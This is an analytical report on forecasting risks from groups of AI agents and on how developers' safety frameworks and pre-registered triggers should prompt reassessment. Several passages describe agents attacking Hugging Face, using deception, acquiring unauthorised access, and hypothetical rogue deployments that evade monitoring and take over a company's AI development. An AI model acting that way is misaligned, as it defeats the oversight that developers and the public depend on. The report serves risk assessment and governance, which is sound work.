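People can account for propensity and exposure, at least roughly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a May and June 2026 survey of the institute's standing panel of AI experts and superforecasters. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. If such an event happens, the median expert gave a 50% chance that it comes by 2035 and a 25% chance by 2031. Multiplying these medians gives a chance of roughly 31% by 2035 and 16% by 2031.

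None of the six findings that the institute highlights from this survey concerns groups of agents, but MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* does cover them. In it, 272 experts rated 24 risks, including "multi-agent risks", a category that includes conflict, collusion and cascading failures. The experts gave each of the 24 risks a more than 5% chance of causing catastrophic harm between 2025 and 2030, even if companies and governments take cost-effective precautions. Without further precautions, they gave 18 of the risks a chance of at least 10%. Catastrophic harm means, for example, over a million deaths, over $100 billion in damage or the collapse of democratic norms.

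These answers don't give an assessor much to work with. The category covers everything from a price cartel to a crash of automated traders, and a forecast for all of it gives no date for any particular threshold. The 24 percentages also can't simply be combined. If the 18 larger risks were independent and each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be:

1 − 0.9^18 = 85%

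That is far above the 16% by 2031 that follows from the other panel's medians, even though that panel counted events with as few as 50 deaths. The two groups of experts may disagree, and MIT's definition includes harms that nobody can count in deaths or dollars. But much of the gap probably comes from overlap among the 24 headings, since a single cyberattack by a group of agents could belong under several of them.

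A more useful question would tie the forecast to an indicator. In a pilot of this approach, METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight experts and ten superforecasters how fast AI would progress, and how that would affect society, given certain hypothetical test results. For groups of agents, a question might read: "If, by June 2027, ten agents complete this attack twice as often as one agent with the same compute, how likely is a real attack of this kind by June 2028?" Conditional trees are a way to find such questions, and the answers would show which test results are worth obtaining.

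### How well have forecasters done?

In a survey by the AI Digest, 421 people forecast AI progress by the end of 2025. According to Epoch AI, the median forecast was almost exactly right for RE-Bench and for FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, and seven points too high for SWE-bench Verified. For Cybench, a hacking test, it was 20 points too low, and the statistical method was 16 points too low. Cybench is the most closely connected of these benchmarks to a danger threshold. Some forecasters hadn't extrapolated the existing trend, and others expected developers to avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test.

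The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its own risk ratings, which is close to asking whether a developer will judge its models dangerous. The median forecast was 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. All three ratings rose. OpenAI dropped a fourth category, persuasion, so that question could not be resolved. The Brier score, the average squared gap between a forecast and what happened, was 0.26. Answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25, so the crowd did no better than chance on these questions. Three questions are too few to show that it would do badly on others.

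The Forecasting Research Institute's panel has mostly expected too little progress. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that in late 2025, the median expert predicted that the best score on a set of hard programming problems would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. The institute concluded that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress, and its earlier study had found the same on three other benchmarks.

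That example is weaker than it looks, because the set had only 15 problems, as a reader pointed out under the post. GPT-5.2 solved five of them, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 12% to 62%. But the pattern recurred in the spring of 2026, when the panel forecast the longest 80% time horizon that METR would measure by the end of the year. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives medians of 3.4 hours for experts and 3.5 for superforecasters. On 8 May, before the survey had even closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. (Naam's figure of 4 hours would already be above both medians.)

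Other forecasters have expected faster progress than occurred. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent during 2027. The group's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) finds that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the predicted pace. For example, the group had expected a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue, however, grew slightly faster than predicted.

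The 65% figure depends on how the group weights its predictions. The group averages over categories such as compute and revenue because 7 of the 15 individual predictions concern compute. The median over individual predictions is 84%. Time horizons grew at 104% of the pace predicted by a central version of the group's model, but at 66% of the pace shown in its published graph, which contained an error.

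To correct the scenario's dates, one can divide the predicted waiting time by the pace. The start of 2027 was 21 months away at publication, and 21 / 0.65 is about 32 months, so that date moves to late 2027. The end of 2027 was 33 months away and moves to mid-2029. The group then shifts both dates later, to between mid-2028 and mid-2030, because it expects growth in compute and staff to slow.

Any assessor could grade and correct their own forecasts in the same way, but no single correction suits every forecaster. Adjusting every forecast toward faster progress would have made the institute's panel more accurate and *AI 2027* less accurate.

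### Conditions that tend to hold together

A harmful act by a group of agents usually depends on several conditions. Suppose an attack requires four: the agents can sustain a long attack, they can divide the work, some of them attempt it without instructions, and enough of them run where they can reach one another. If each condition has a 50% chance of holding by a certain date and the conditions are independent, the chance that all four hold is 0.5⁴, or about 6%. If the conditions always occur together, the chance is 50%.

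Shared causes produce something in between. Say that AI progress is equally likely to be fast or slow. Each condition has an 80% chance of holding if progress is fast and a 20% chance if it is slow, so each still has a 50% chance overall. The chance of all four is then:

0.5 × 0.8⁴ + 0.5 × 0.2⁴ = 21%

AI indicators probably share causes. A single factor accounts for most of the variation in benchmark scores, so a model that gets better at long tasks will probably get better at hacking too. Experts' forecasts also move together. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel to consider a slow and a rapid scenario for AI progress up to 2030. The median expert's probability of an AI catastrophe that kills over 10% of humanity by 2050 rose from 1% in the slow scenario to 5% in the rapid one, and expected cybercrime losses in 2031 rose from $46 billion to $70 billion.

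To turn this into dates, we can give each condition a score:

score = √0.8 × (shared factor) + √0.2 × (the condition's own factor)

Both factors follow a standard normal distribution, so the shared factor accounts for 80% of the variation. A condition holds by a given date if its score exceeds a threshold that falls every year. The yearly probabilities for single conditions in the table are invented.

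| By the end of | Each condition holds | All four, if independent | All four, with 80% shared variation | All four, if they always occur together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 30% | 1% | 15% | 30% |
| 2028 | 50% | 6% | 31% | 50% |
| 2029 | 70% | 24% | 53% | 70% |
| 2030 | 90% | 66% | 81% | 90% |

The attack is more likely than not to be possible by the end of 2028 if all the conditions arrive at once (the last column), by late 2029 if they share some variation, and by autumn 2030 if they are independent. Multiplying the probabilities without checking whether the conditions are independent therefore gives a date almost two years later than assuming they all arrive at once, and it greatly understates the risk in 2027.

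However, the 80% comes from comparing models' benchmark scores, and only the first two conditions are abilities. The other two depend on how companies train and deploy their agents. Treating the four conditions as two pairs, with 80% shared variation within each pair and none between them, gives about 40% × 40% = 16% for the end of 2028.

A shared cause can also make one condition more likely and another less likely. Alarming abilities can lead companies and governments to restrict access, which lowers exposure. Anthropic held back its Mythos model voluntarily, and in June 2026 the US government suspended foreigners' access to two of the company's later models. If restrictions reliably followed each rise in ability, all four conditions would rarely hold together, and the true figure could be below 6%, so assuming independence is not cautious and does not give a lower bound.

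### Uncertainty about the threshold itself

So far the calculation treats each condition as something an assessor would recognise. In practice, nobody knows what level of ability a group needs before it can do serious harm. Suppose that an assessor's best guess is members with a time horizon of 160 hours, with two chances in three that the true level lies between about 57 and 453 hours. That is an uncertainty of one and a half doublings in either direction. Suppose also that the best models now have a horizon of 40 hours, which doubles every four months. Under a normal distribution, the chance that the models have passed the level is:

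P = Φ((doublings from now − 2) / 1.5)

Φ is the share of a normal distribution that lies below a given value, and the 2 is the number of doublings from 40 hours to 160. The chance is 9% today, 25% after four months, 50% after eight and 75% after a year. A forecast that gives only the central date, eight months from now, leaves out the 9% chance today.

The spread comes entirely from uncertainty about the threshold, because the example assumes a perfectly known trend. One and a half doublings correspond to six months. If uncertainty about the trend independently adds three months, the total is √(6² + 3²), or 6.7 months. Removing all doubt about the trend would only bring that down to six months. On these invented but not unreasonable numbers, research into where the threshold lies would improve the forecast much more than a better chart of time horizons. Testers could run groups of older and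 newer models on the same harmful task, in isolation, and see at what level of individual ability the groups start to succeed.

### Cotra's six-month forecast

Ajeya Cotra, one of the three outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack, has put a date on one danger from groups of agents. She calls it a "rogue deployment", meaning agents that keep themselves running inside an AI company, hidden from its staff. In a personal view published at the end of August 2026 and quoted by the newsletter Platformer, she said the most advanced agents "will likely be capable of establishing such a rogue deployment in six months", or by about the end of February 2027.

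Cotra also wrote that the incident felt like more than half of the way to an AI takeover. She was comparing it with the cheating by single agents that researchers knew of six months earlier, not giving a takeover a 50% probability. Some readers thought she was predicting a takeover within six months, and a few days later she added an explanation. Her date applies only to the first step. In later steps, which she calls plausible, the hidden agents would draw newer models into the group, weaken the company's monitoring and gradually gain control of its AI development. These steps are far from independent, because disabling the monitoring would make every later step easier.

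The forecast is hard to settle because it concerns what agents will be capable of. Discovery of such a deployment before March would show that Cotra was right, but she could also be right if nobody discovers one, since capable agents might not try, or might succeed without anyone noticing. A fair test would put agents in a realistic copy of a developer's internal network, with its usual monitoring, and instruct them to stay hidden for, say, 30 days. The forecast would also need a success rate that counts as "capable" and a number in place of "likely", which one reader may take as 60% and another as 90%.

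Cotra has a good record on shorter-term questions, having come third among the 421 forecasters in the AI Digest survey. But that survey was mostly about benchmark scores, revenue and companies' own risk ratings, which are different from an event like a hidden deployment.

Most of the replies discuss how worried to be, and few address the date. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 471*, fears that AI systems coordinate better than people and much faster. 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, considers it possible in *'Warning shots' for AI* that loss of control causes a global catastrophe within one to ten years. Hardly anything that happens next year could contradict so wide a range, so Cotra's forecast is more useful to an assessor, even if it turns out to be wrong.

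A more sceptical reader suggested that the agents were only trying very hard to complete their task, and used messages and deception because these happened to help. Such agents would have little reason to maintain a hidden operation after the task ends. This is compatible with Cotra's argument. She expects agents to have the capability within six months, but says they would be motivated to use it only after another jump in tendencies such as their deceptiveness and the scale of their cooperation. She gives no date for that jump, so anyone forecasting an actual rogue deployment has to estimate separately whether and when agents will have the motive.

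### Jumps that smooth trends can hide

Extrapolation assumes that the next step will resemble the last few, an assumption that has already failed for hacking ability. Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) argues that the capability shouldn't have surprised anyone, because benchmarks had shown before July that the best models could carry out such an attack. But Mythos and GPT-5.6 Sol were both far above the earlier trend on Epoch's index of hacking ability. A forecaster who had extended that trend a year before would have expected this level of ability to arrive later than it did.

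Researchers disagree about how real such jumps are. According to Pimpale and colleagues, Srivastava and colleagues noticed in 2022 that models' scores on some tasks rose suddenly, and Wei and colleagues examined such "emergent abilities" in more detail. In 2023 Schaeffer and colleagues showed that many of the jumps depend on how researchers score the task, and that the same results can jump on one measure and rise smoothly on another.

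For example, suppose that an answer counts only if all ten of its steps are right. As the success rate per step rises from 70% to 80%, 90% and 95%, the share of fully correct answers rises from 3% to 11%, 35% and 60%. Steady improvement on each step therefore produces a sharp rise in the final score. This mostly helps forecasters, because the rate per step gives a warning while the final score is still close to zero. But the jump matters, because the final score tracks the harm. A break-in that fails at the last step does much less damage than one that succeeds.

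A population's behavior can also change abruptly when no individual changes much. The sociologist Mark Granovetter described this mechanism in 1978, using riots as an example. Suppose 100 agents share a message board. One will attack an outside company unprompted, a second will join if one other has attacked, a third will join if two others have, and so on, so all 100 end up attacking. If the second agent instead waits for two others, only the first agent attacks, though the average number of others that an agent waits for has risen only from 49.5 to 49.51. Testing each agent alone would give the same results for both populations, with one attacker and 99 agents that do nothing.

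Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli studied tipping points in populations of language-model agents in 2025. The Hugging Face attack may also have had a tipping point, since most of the agents already established on the board soon joined in. However, nearly all the sampled agents were interested in the scorer, so many of them may have had their own reasons to join and would have done so without the others' example.

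An experiment could separate these explanations. Testers would instruct some agents, the starters, to begin an unauthorised but harmless action, then place them among a hundred ordinary agents and vary the number of starters from zero to twenty. If the ordinary agents act just as often without any starters, they have their own reasons for acting. If participation rises in step with the number of starters, extending a trend is reasonable. If participation jumps from a handful of agents to nearly all of them when the starters increase from, say, four to five, the average agent's behaviour is a poor basis for a forecast, and the assessor should estimate how soon five such agents will turn up in the same place.

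## Which rules for repeating a risk assessment exist today?

Forecasts like these, including a verdict of "not yet dangerous", go out of date within months, so risk assessments have to be repeated. At present, the rules requiring this come mostly from documents that AI companies have written for themselves. The most detailed is Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now in version 3.4. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* serve the same purpose, and according to Anthropic, both appeared within a few months of its own first policy in 2023. The main public counterpart is the safety and security chapter of the European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies sign voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

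| Rules | What reopens an assessment | Longest interval | Dated forecast | Groups of agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | A significantly more capable public model, or an internal one with significantly higher risks | Six months | Not required | No threshold |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 version | A test score above an alert threshold | No fixed number | Only implied by the alert threshold | No threshold |
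| OpenAI, 2025 version | A new or changed deployment that could plausibly reach a threshold | None for a model already assessed | Not required | No threshold |
| EU code of practice | Trigger points set by the developer, serious incidents, near misses | Six months for the most capable models, with exceptions | Required for the next risk tier | Collusion listed as a source of risk |

### Compute, calendars and alert thresholds

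Anthropic's first policy required the company to repeat its risk assessment when a model's effective compute had grown fourfold, or after three months of improvements made after the main training. Effective compute counts better algorithms as if they were extra hardware, so tripling both compute and efficiency gives a ninefold increase. The policy also called for a safety margin between the latest result and the dangerous level, large enough to cover a sixfold increase in effective compute, so a model would be retested before it could use up the margin.

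In October 2024 Anthropic extended the interval from three months to six and dropped the sixfold figure. It explained that the shorter interval had led teams to prioritize frequent testing over thorough testing, and that nobody could yet predict precisely how large the margin should be. Anthropic (2026) adds on its policy updates page that its last round under the old rule finished three days late, and that some of the tests lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step. These are fair reasons for a longer interval, since a rushed test can understate what a model can do.

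The current version has no compute trigger, which matters if progress speeds up. Anthropic illustrates a doubled pace with effective compute that normally grows ninefold a year. At that normal rate, a fourfold increase takes almost eight months, so a six-month deadline comes first. At double the pace, effective compute grows 81-fold a year. A fourfold increase then takes less than four months, so a compute trigger would have shortened the interval automatically. In six months, effective compute would grow ninefold, which would exceed the old margin. The trigger would have to include gains from better algorithms, however, because METR found that faster growth in training compute did not cause Anthropic's recent acceleration.

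Google DeepMind sets an alert threshold below the dangerous level. A score above the alert threshold means that a model might reach the dangerous level before the next round of tests. As an invented example, suppose the dangerous level is a time horizon of 160 hours and tests take place every six months. If the horizon doubles every four months, it grows 2.8-fold between tests, so the alert threshold has to be about 57 hours. If it doubles every two months, the threshold has to be 20 hours. The company's 2025 framework allows it to lower the threshold or test more often when progress speeds up, but doesn't commit it to a formula.

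### What Anthropic has to do now

Under version 3.4, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers the company's models as of a date up to 30 days before publication, so its information can be seven months old by the time the next report appears.

Anthropic's policy requires an analysis between reports in two cases. The first is when Anthropic publicly releases a model that it judges significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. The second is when it determines that a model only its staff can use poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than earlier models. In the second case, Anthropic has 30 days from that determination to publish the analysis. The policy sets no deadline for making the determination, so a dangerous model could be in internal use for some time before the 30 days start.

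The policy requires Anthropic to describe how it will keep monitoring the risks, but not to estimate when it will reach the next threshold. The 2024 version came closer to a forecast because it called for informal estimates of how further scaling and research would change a model's results on the same tests.

Anthropic has sometimes done more than its rules required when tests gave no clear answer. In February 2026 it determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the research threshold then in force, but said that ruling this out had become increasingly difficult and more subjective than it would like. When it launched Opus 4.5, it had already promised to write a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable. This extra scrutiny seems a better response to doubt than more argument about whether a model has crossed the threshold.

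Outside checks are weaker. Anthropic commissions a yearly review of whether it followed its own procedures. It must let outsiders review the substance of a Risk Report only if the report covers a "highly capable" model and has significant redactions, or if the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps govern the company, asks for a review. A model counts as highly capable once Anthropic concludes that it crosses the threshold for automated research, so the first condition depends on the company's own judgment.

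### OpenAI's rules after the July attack

OpenAI's framework covers severe harm, which it defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The attack on Hugging Face did far less harm than that, but OpenAI said in July that it would take its review of the incident to its Safety and Security Committee and Safety Advisory Group under the framework.

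In August, OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it was strengthening its safeguards because of the attack and preliminary evidence that its Astra model might meet the framework's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that the company is rewriting the framework itself. OpenAI also made a new form of monitoring mandatory for its most capable training runs, which requires about 20% extra compute. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), a significant number of research workloads stayed on hold until they could meet a stricter security standard.

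So OpenAI did reopen its assessment after an incident, and the response was substantial. But the company decided for itself which incident was serious enough. Agents had reached the internet without permission in May and gained administrator access to an internal service in June, and neither event led to a rewrite. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published the new framework by mid-November, so it isn't yet clear whether a future near miss would oblige the company to act.

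OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has risk tiers for cyber offence, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for harmful manipulation and for loss of control. These are also the four risks that every signatory to the EU code must assess. A group of agents that escapes supervision would presumably belong under loss of control, but the framework has no tier specifically for groups.

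### What the EU code adds

The EU code is the only one of the four texts that requires a dated forecast. A developer has to estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier its models have reached so far. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and the developer has to explain its assumptions and uncertainties. An assessor of agent groups would need something similar. However, the estimate is part of a framework that developers send to the EU's AI Office, and the code requires them to publish only a summary, and only where necessary. Outsiders may therefore be unable to check later whether the forecast was accurate.

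The code also requires lighter evaluations at trigger points throughout a model's life. Developers can define these points by time, training compute, stage of development, who has access to the model or which tools it can use. That list suits groups of agents fairly well, since giving thousands of agents a shared tool changes the risk even if the model stays the same. But developers choose the numbers, and the code's wording would let them set a trigger point at a tenfold increase in compute instead of a twofold one if they could justify it.

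Developers must update their report to the AI Office at least every six months for their most capable models, with exceptions such as for a model that hasn't changed. They must update it sooner if new evidence seriously weakens the case that the risk is acceptable. Such evidence includes near misses and incidents with similar models, so an attack by OpenAI's agents could oblige a competitor to reassess its own agents. Developers must also review their whole framework every year.

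An appendix to the code lists self-replication and collusion with other AI systems among possible sources of risk. Signatories must consider both when identifying risks, so the code goes further than the companies' own thresholds. But it doesn't specify how many agents to test together or what result would be too high.

In Illinois, SB 315 provides for annual audits. These guarantee that a company is reviewed again even if it would rather not be, but they are a slow safeguard by themselves. If time horizons double every four months, they grow eightfold between audits.

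METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* shows that most of these elements can fit in one short document. It is a non-binding template for developers whose models trail the leading ones. A developer that adopted it would repeat its assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute or after six months. It would also regularly tell its chief executive when it expected to reach the thresholds, and discuss those forecasts with an outside auditor every three to six months.

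The template also mentions groups of agents, as one way to get a model's best performance. To show that a model can't do a task, the developer has to try running several copies together if that improves the chance of success. This would catch a danger that someone creates on purpose by setting up a team, but not one that arises when agents find each other and start something nobody asked for, because the developer only tests setups it builds itself.

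### A verdict overtaken by an incident

METR's spring 2026 assessment shows the weakness of a schedule based only on dates. As Futurism (2026) reports, METR concluded that agents from February and March could not have hidden a large rogue deployment from an active investigation by the company, or kept it running against a determined effort to shut it down. METR also warned that this could change rapidly. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, before METR was due to repeat the assessment late in the year.

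The attack is a good reason to reassess whether agents could survive an investigation, because they coordinated on a large scale for days before staff understood what was happening. It doesn't show that the verdict was wrong. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, is newer than the agents METR assessed, and nobody at OpenAI was actively investigating while hundreds of agents worked together, so the attack didn't test whether they could survive an investigation.

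The nine months from March to December were too long to wait for a repeat assessment, because time horizons grow almost fivefold in that time if they double every four months. No repeat seems to have appeared by mid-November. METR's two reports on Anthropic that month address the speed of AI research instead. The closest thing to an update is Cotra's personal forecast that agents would probably be capable of a hidden deployment by about the end of February 2027.

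### Has Anthropic crossed its own threshold?

Anthropic's rules have had a harder test, because outsiders and the company disagreed publicly about whether it had reached one of its thresholds, on the automation of AI research. The threshold is met if models can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if there is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress for reasons probably related to automation.

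For the second, Anthropic must "observe or expect double the rate of progress" in overall capabilities, compared with two baselines:

r ≥ 2 × r₁ and r ≥ 2 × r₂

Here r is the actual or expected rate, r₁ is the rate Anthropic would expect without a significant contribution from AI, and r₂ is the fastest rate it has seen without such a contribution over at least three generations of models. It must also be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, so that progress seems likely to accelerate further if the trend continues. Doubling means two years' progress in one year, which isn't the same as researchers getting twice as much done.

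In its August Risk Report, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR, which saw the private version, calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's figures. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved, at both METR and Anthropic, leaned towards thinking that they hadn't. The measurement is too uncertain for the difference between 1.97 and 2 to settle whether they had.

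METR's broader study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), then estimated that progress had roughly doubled by October. In a comment quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz, Cotra compared the study with Anthropic's policy and wrote that the threshold appeared to have been crossed already.

Her conclusion is easiest to reach if both baselines refer to past progress. But r₁ could also mean the rate at which Anthropic would be progressing today without AI's help. METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI. If the causes add up, progress without AI would now be 1.2 times as fast as before, and the actual rate would be about 1.7 times that baseline (2 / 1.2). On this reading, progress would have to be about 2.4 times as fast as before (2 × 1.2) to meet the threshold. That is within METR's range of 1.3 to 3, but above its best estimate.

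There is also some doubt about the doubling itself. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez reports the philosopher Toby Ord's objection that Anthropic trained its Mythos model in a much larger run than earlier models. Such an increase usually brings a one-off jump, Ord argues, and allowing for it reduces the measured speed-up to about 1.4. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replies that the test scores were not METR's main evidence, only the part that Anthropic allowed it to publish. Both points are reasonable, but outsiders cannot weigh them against each other because of the redactions.

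*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares three versions of the documents for Anthropic's public share offering. On 26 October the company warned investors that it might not recognise a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had already happened and that it might "imminently" meet the threshold. On 10 November it announced that it had met the threshold. It based this on its general pace of progress and on the models it expects to build, not on its observations of current ones.

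Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) also reports that Anthropic had released Claude Mythos 5.2 the day before. According to its documentation, the model did not meet the threshold, though this conclusion was somewhat uncertain. The two statements are compatible because one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading.

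Counting expectations makes sense for a warning, because the research behind a faster trend is already finished by the time the trend shows up in benchmark scores. A rule based on scores alone would give less lead time. But outsiders can't check the forecast. Zinner points out that the filing names no future models and doesn't say how large the expected acceleration is or when it will come, and the forecasts that METR saw were among the redacted material. According to ETV Bharat, McCandlish promised on 5 November to publish a report "in the coming weeks" on where the company stands against its policy. That report could supply the missing figures.

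The determination also leaves a gap in the rules. Outside review is required when a redacted Risk Report covers a model that crosses the threshold. If the threshold is met only because of future models, Anthropic could argue that no current model qualifies. The 30-day deadline may not apply either, because it depends on a finding about a particular internal model. The next regular Risk Report is due by February 2027.

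### The weaker promise to pause

Crossing a threshold used to have firmer consequences. Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy committed the company not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. Version 3, from February 2026, dropped that unconditional commitment.

Anthropic's stated reason is that the overall risk depends on every developer. It argues that if one company paused while others continued with weak safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace of development, and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. It acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen but thought it likely enough to prepare for. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says it can't commit to following those recommendations on its own.

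Anthropic's plans for the research threshold include ambitious security projects, detailed records of all critical AI development, and systematic tests of whether its models have dangerous tendencies. Many of the specific goals are in a separate roadmap. GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, notes in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the goals are "no hard commitments", although Anthropic says that missing them would reflect poorly on it.

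The policy still commits Anthropic to delay development in two situations, both of which depend on competitors. The first is when Anthropic has developed or will soon develop a highly capable model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor is about to do the same. It must then delay as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. The second is when strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model can make that case. Anthropic must then match their safeguards. Anthropic may also pause in other circumstances, and says it would strongly consider doing so.

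The argument about competitors is serious, because a pause by one company might achieve little. But the conditions will be hard to meet, and Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether they apply. The argument also doesn't justify testing less often or keeping the results vague, since a company can repeat an assessment without waiting for anyone else. Anthropic can now find in a new assessment that a threshold has been crossed without being obliged to stop anything.

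## How should assessors fix in advance what would change their verdict?

Most existing rules let a developer see the results before deciding whether they are serious enough to reopen an assessment. By then a product launch may depend on the answer, and people can usually find a reason to discount one bad result. An assessor can avoid this by setting an update trigger in advance, which is an observation or date that requires the assessor to reopen the verdict. Pre-registering the trigger means publishing the test, the threshold and the decision rule before anyone knows the results.

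### If-then commitments

Update triggers resemble if-then commitments, which have the form "if an AI model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place". If the safeguards aren't ready, the developer delays the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls such commitments a key part of companies' safety frameworks. In *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, Karnofsky (2024) gives an example where X, the "tripwire capability", is advising a malicious novice well enough to give them a substantial chance of producing and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. People who expect that capability soon and people who think it will never arrive can both accept the commitment, because if it never arrives, the developer has to do little more than run the tests.

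Testing for the tripwire directly would be slow and partly unethical, so developers mostly use strictly easier tasks, such as answering questions about biology. A model that fails the easier task is very unlikely to manage the harder one, so failure supports a verdict of "not yet dangerous". Once models pass, the test no longer shows whether they are dangerous. Karnofsky also recommends a buffer, making the safeguards mandatory when tests suggest that the tripwire is near.

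An update trigger only requires the assessor to reconsider the verdict, so it is easier to keep than an if-then commitment, even for a company that won't pause unless others do.

### What a trigger has to state

If a trigger leaves out a detail, someone can fill it in later, when they know which choice gives the convenient answer. The table shows a complete entry for self-replication, with illustrative numbers.

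| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Indicator | Share of runs in which a group of agents sets up a working copy of its own model on a machine with ordinary defences |
| Test version | Version 2 of the test, with the exact version of the model |
| Elicitation effort | The best public agent software, 200 staff hours on prompts and tools, and a model trained not to refuse |
| Number of runs | 60, counting every run that starts |
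| Level | A true success rate of 5% |
| Decision rule | Two or more successes reopen the verdict, and fewer than 50 valid runs make the test inconclusive |
| Deadline | A new verdict within 30 days of the second success |
| Who decides | Three named people, at least two from outside the developer |
| Expiry date | The verdict lapses on 1 March 2027 unless a new test supports it |

The expiry date is probably the most important field, because it makes the old verdict lapse if nobody runs the test in time, rather than letting it stand until someone does.

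An assessor who can choose the question format and scoring rule after seeing the answers can often choose the verdict too. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) reports 60,112 pre-registered safety evaluations of six models, some of them arranged as groups of agents. In a related experiment, changing otherwise identical questions from multiple choice to open-ended moved measured safety by about 5 to 20 percentage points. Using a simple keyword rule instead of an AI judge to spot refusals would have created, reversed or overstated four of five exploratory findings. Gringras describes pre-registration as "virtually non-existent" in AI safety evaluation.

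Several recent proposals would change that. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) lists what developers should report about tests for chemical and biological dangers, including the exact model version, the elicitation methods and the number of runs. Developers should also report which results would falsify their conclusion, whether they pre-registered those conditions, and what they predict for the near future. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes publishing a plan before anyone builds the test, including the criteria for selecting and excluding tasks.

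Pre-registration already works for experiments on groups of agents. *Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) used a decision rule with three possible outcomes: a pass, a clean negative, and a "cap" for everything else. Each cap had to be reported with the obstacle behind it and what would remove that obstacle. The third outcome matters for danger thresholds because assessors can easily mistake a broken test for evidence of safety.

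Readers also need to know that nobody has edited the plan. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) locked its plan with a hash, a short code calculated from a file's contents. Changing even one character changes the code, so readers can detect an edit. After every call, the software also compared the model's identifier with the registered one and stopped if they differed. This detects a company replacing the model during a test, provided the identifier changes too.

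### What clinical trials add

Medical regulators learned to ask for plans in advance after serious failures. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, recounts how early drug approvals treated the absence of side effects in small trials as evidence of safety. Disasters such as thalidomide then led to pre-registered trials with enough patients to detect a problem. (Kaur works at the research lab of APIsec, a security company, and also recommends pre-registration for AI safety tests.)

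Researchers who register a clinical trial publish its main outcome, the number of patients and the planned analysis before it begins. If the drug fails on the main outcome and the researchers emphasize a better result on another, readers can see that they switched outcomes. *Reproducibility* (2025) makes the same case for pre-registration in AI research, and acknowledges that it can make projects longer and more stressful.

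Long trials also have planned interim analyses, in which an independent committee reviews the results so far and can stop the trial. Each analysis adds another chance of a false positive. If researchers test a useless drug five times at the usual 5% significance level, the chance that it appears to work at least once is about 14%. To keep the overall chance at 5%, they can fix the number of analyses in advance and require a significance level of about 1.6% at each one. Committees often accept weaker evidence to stop a trial for harm than for benefit, and it makes sense for AI assessors to do the same.

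For a danger threshold, the more worrying mistake is repeating a test until it passes. Suppose that a group of agents truly succeeds at a harmful task 5% of the time. The chance of no successes in 30 runs is:

0.95^30 = 21%

If a developer runs this test five times and publishes only the best result, the chance of getting at least one clean result is 1 − 0.79^5, or about 70%. *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (2026), a protocol for auditing AI research agents, addresses a similar problem by giving auditors a fixed error budget. Every audit they start uses up part of the budget, even if it crashes. An assessor of agent groups could likewise announce each test before it starts and publish every result.

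### How much do clean runs prove?

Even an honest clean sheet is weaker evidence than it looks. If a harmful task truly succeeds with probability p, the chance of no successes in n independent runs is (1 − p)^n. The largest p that is still compatible with this result at 95% confidence is the one for which that chance is 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 / n

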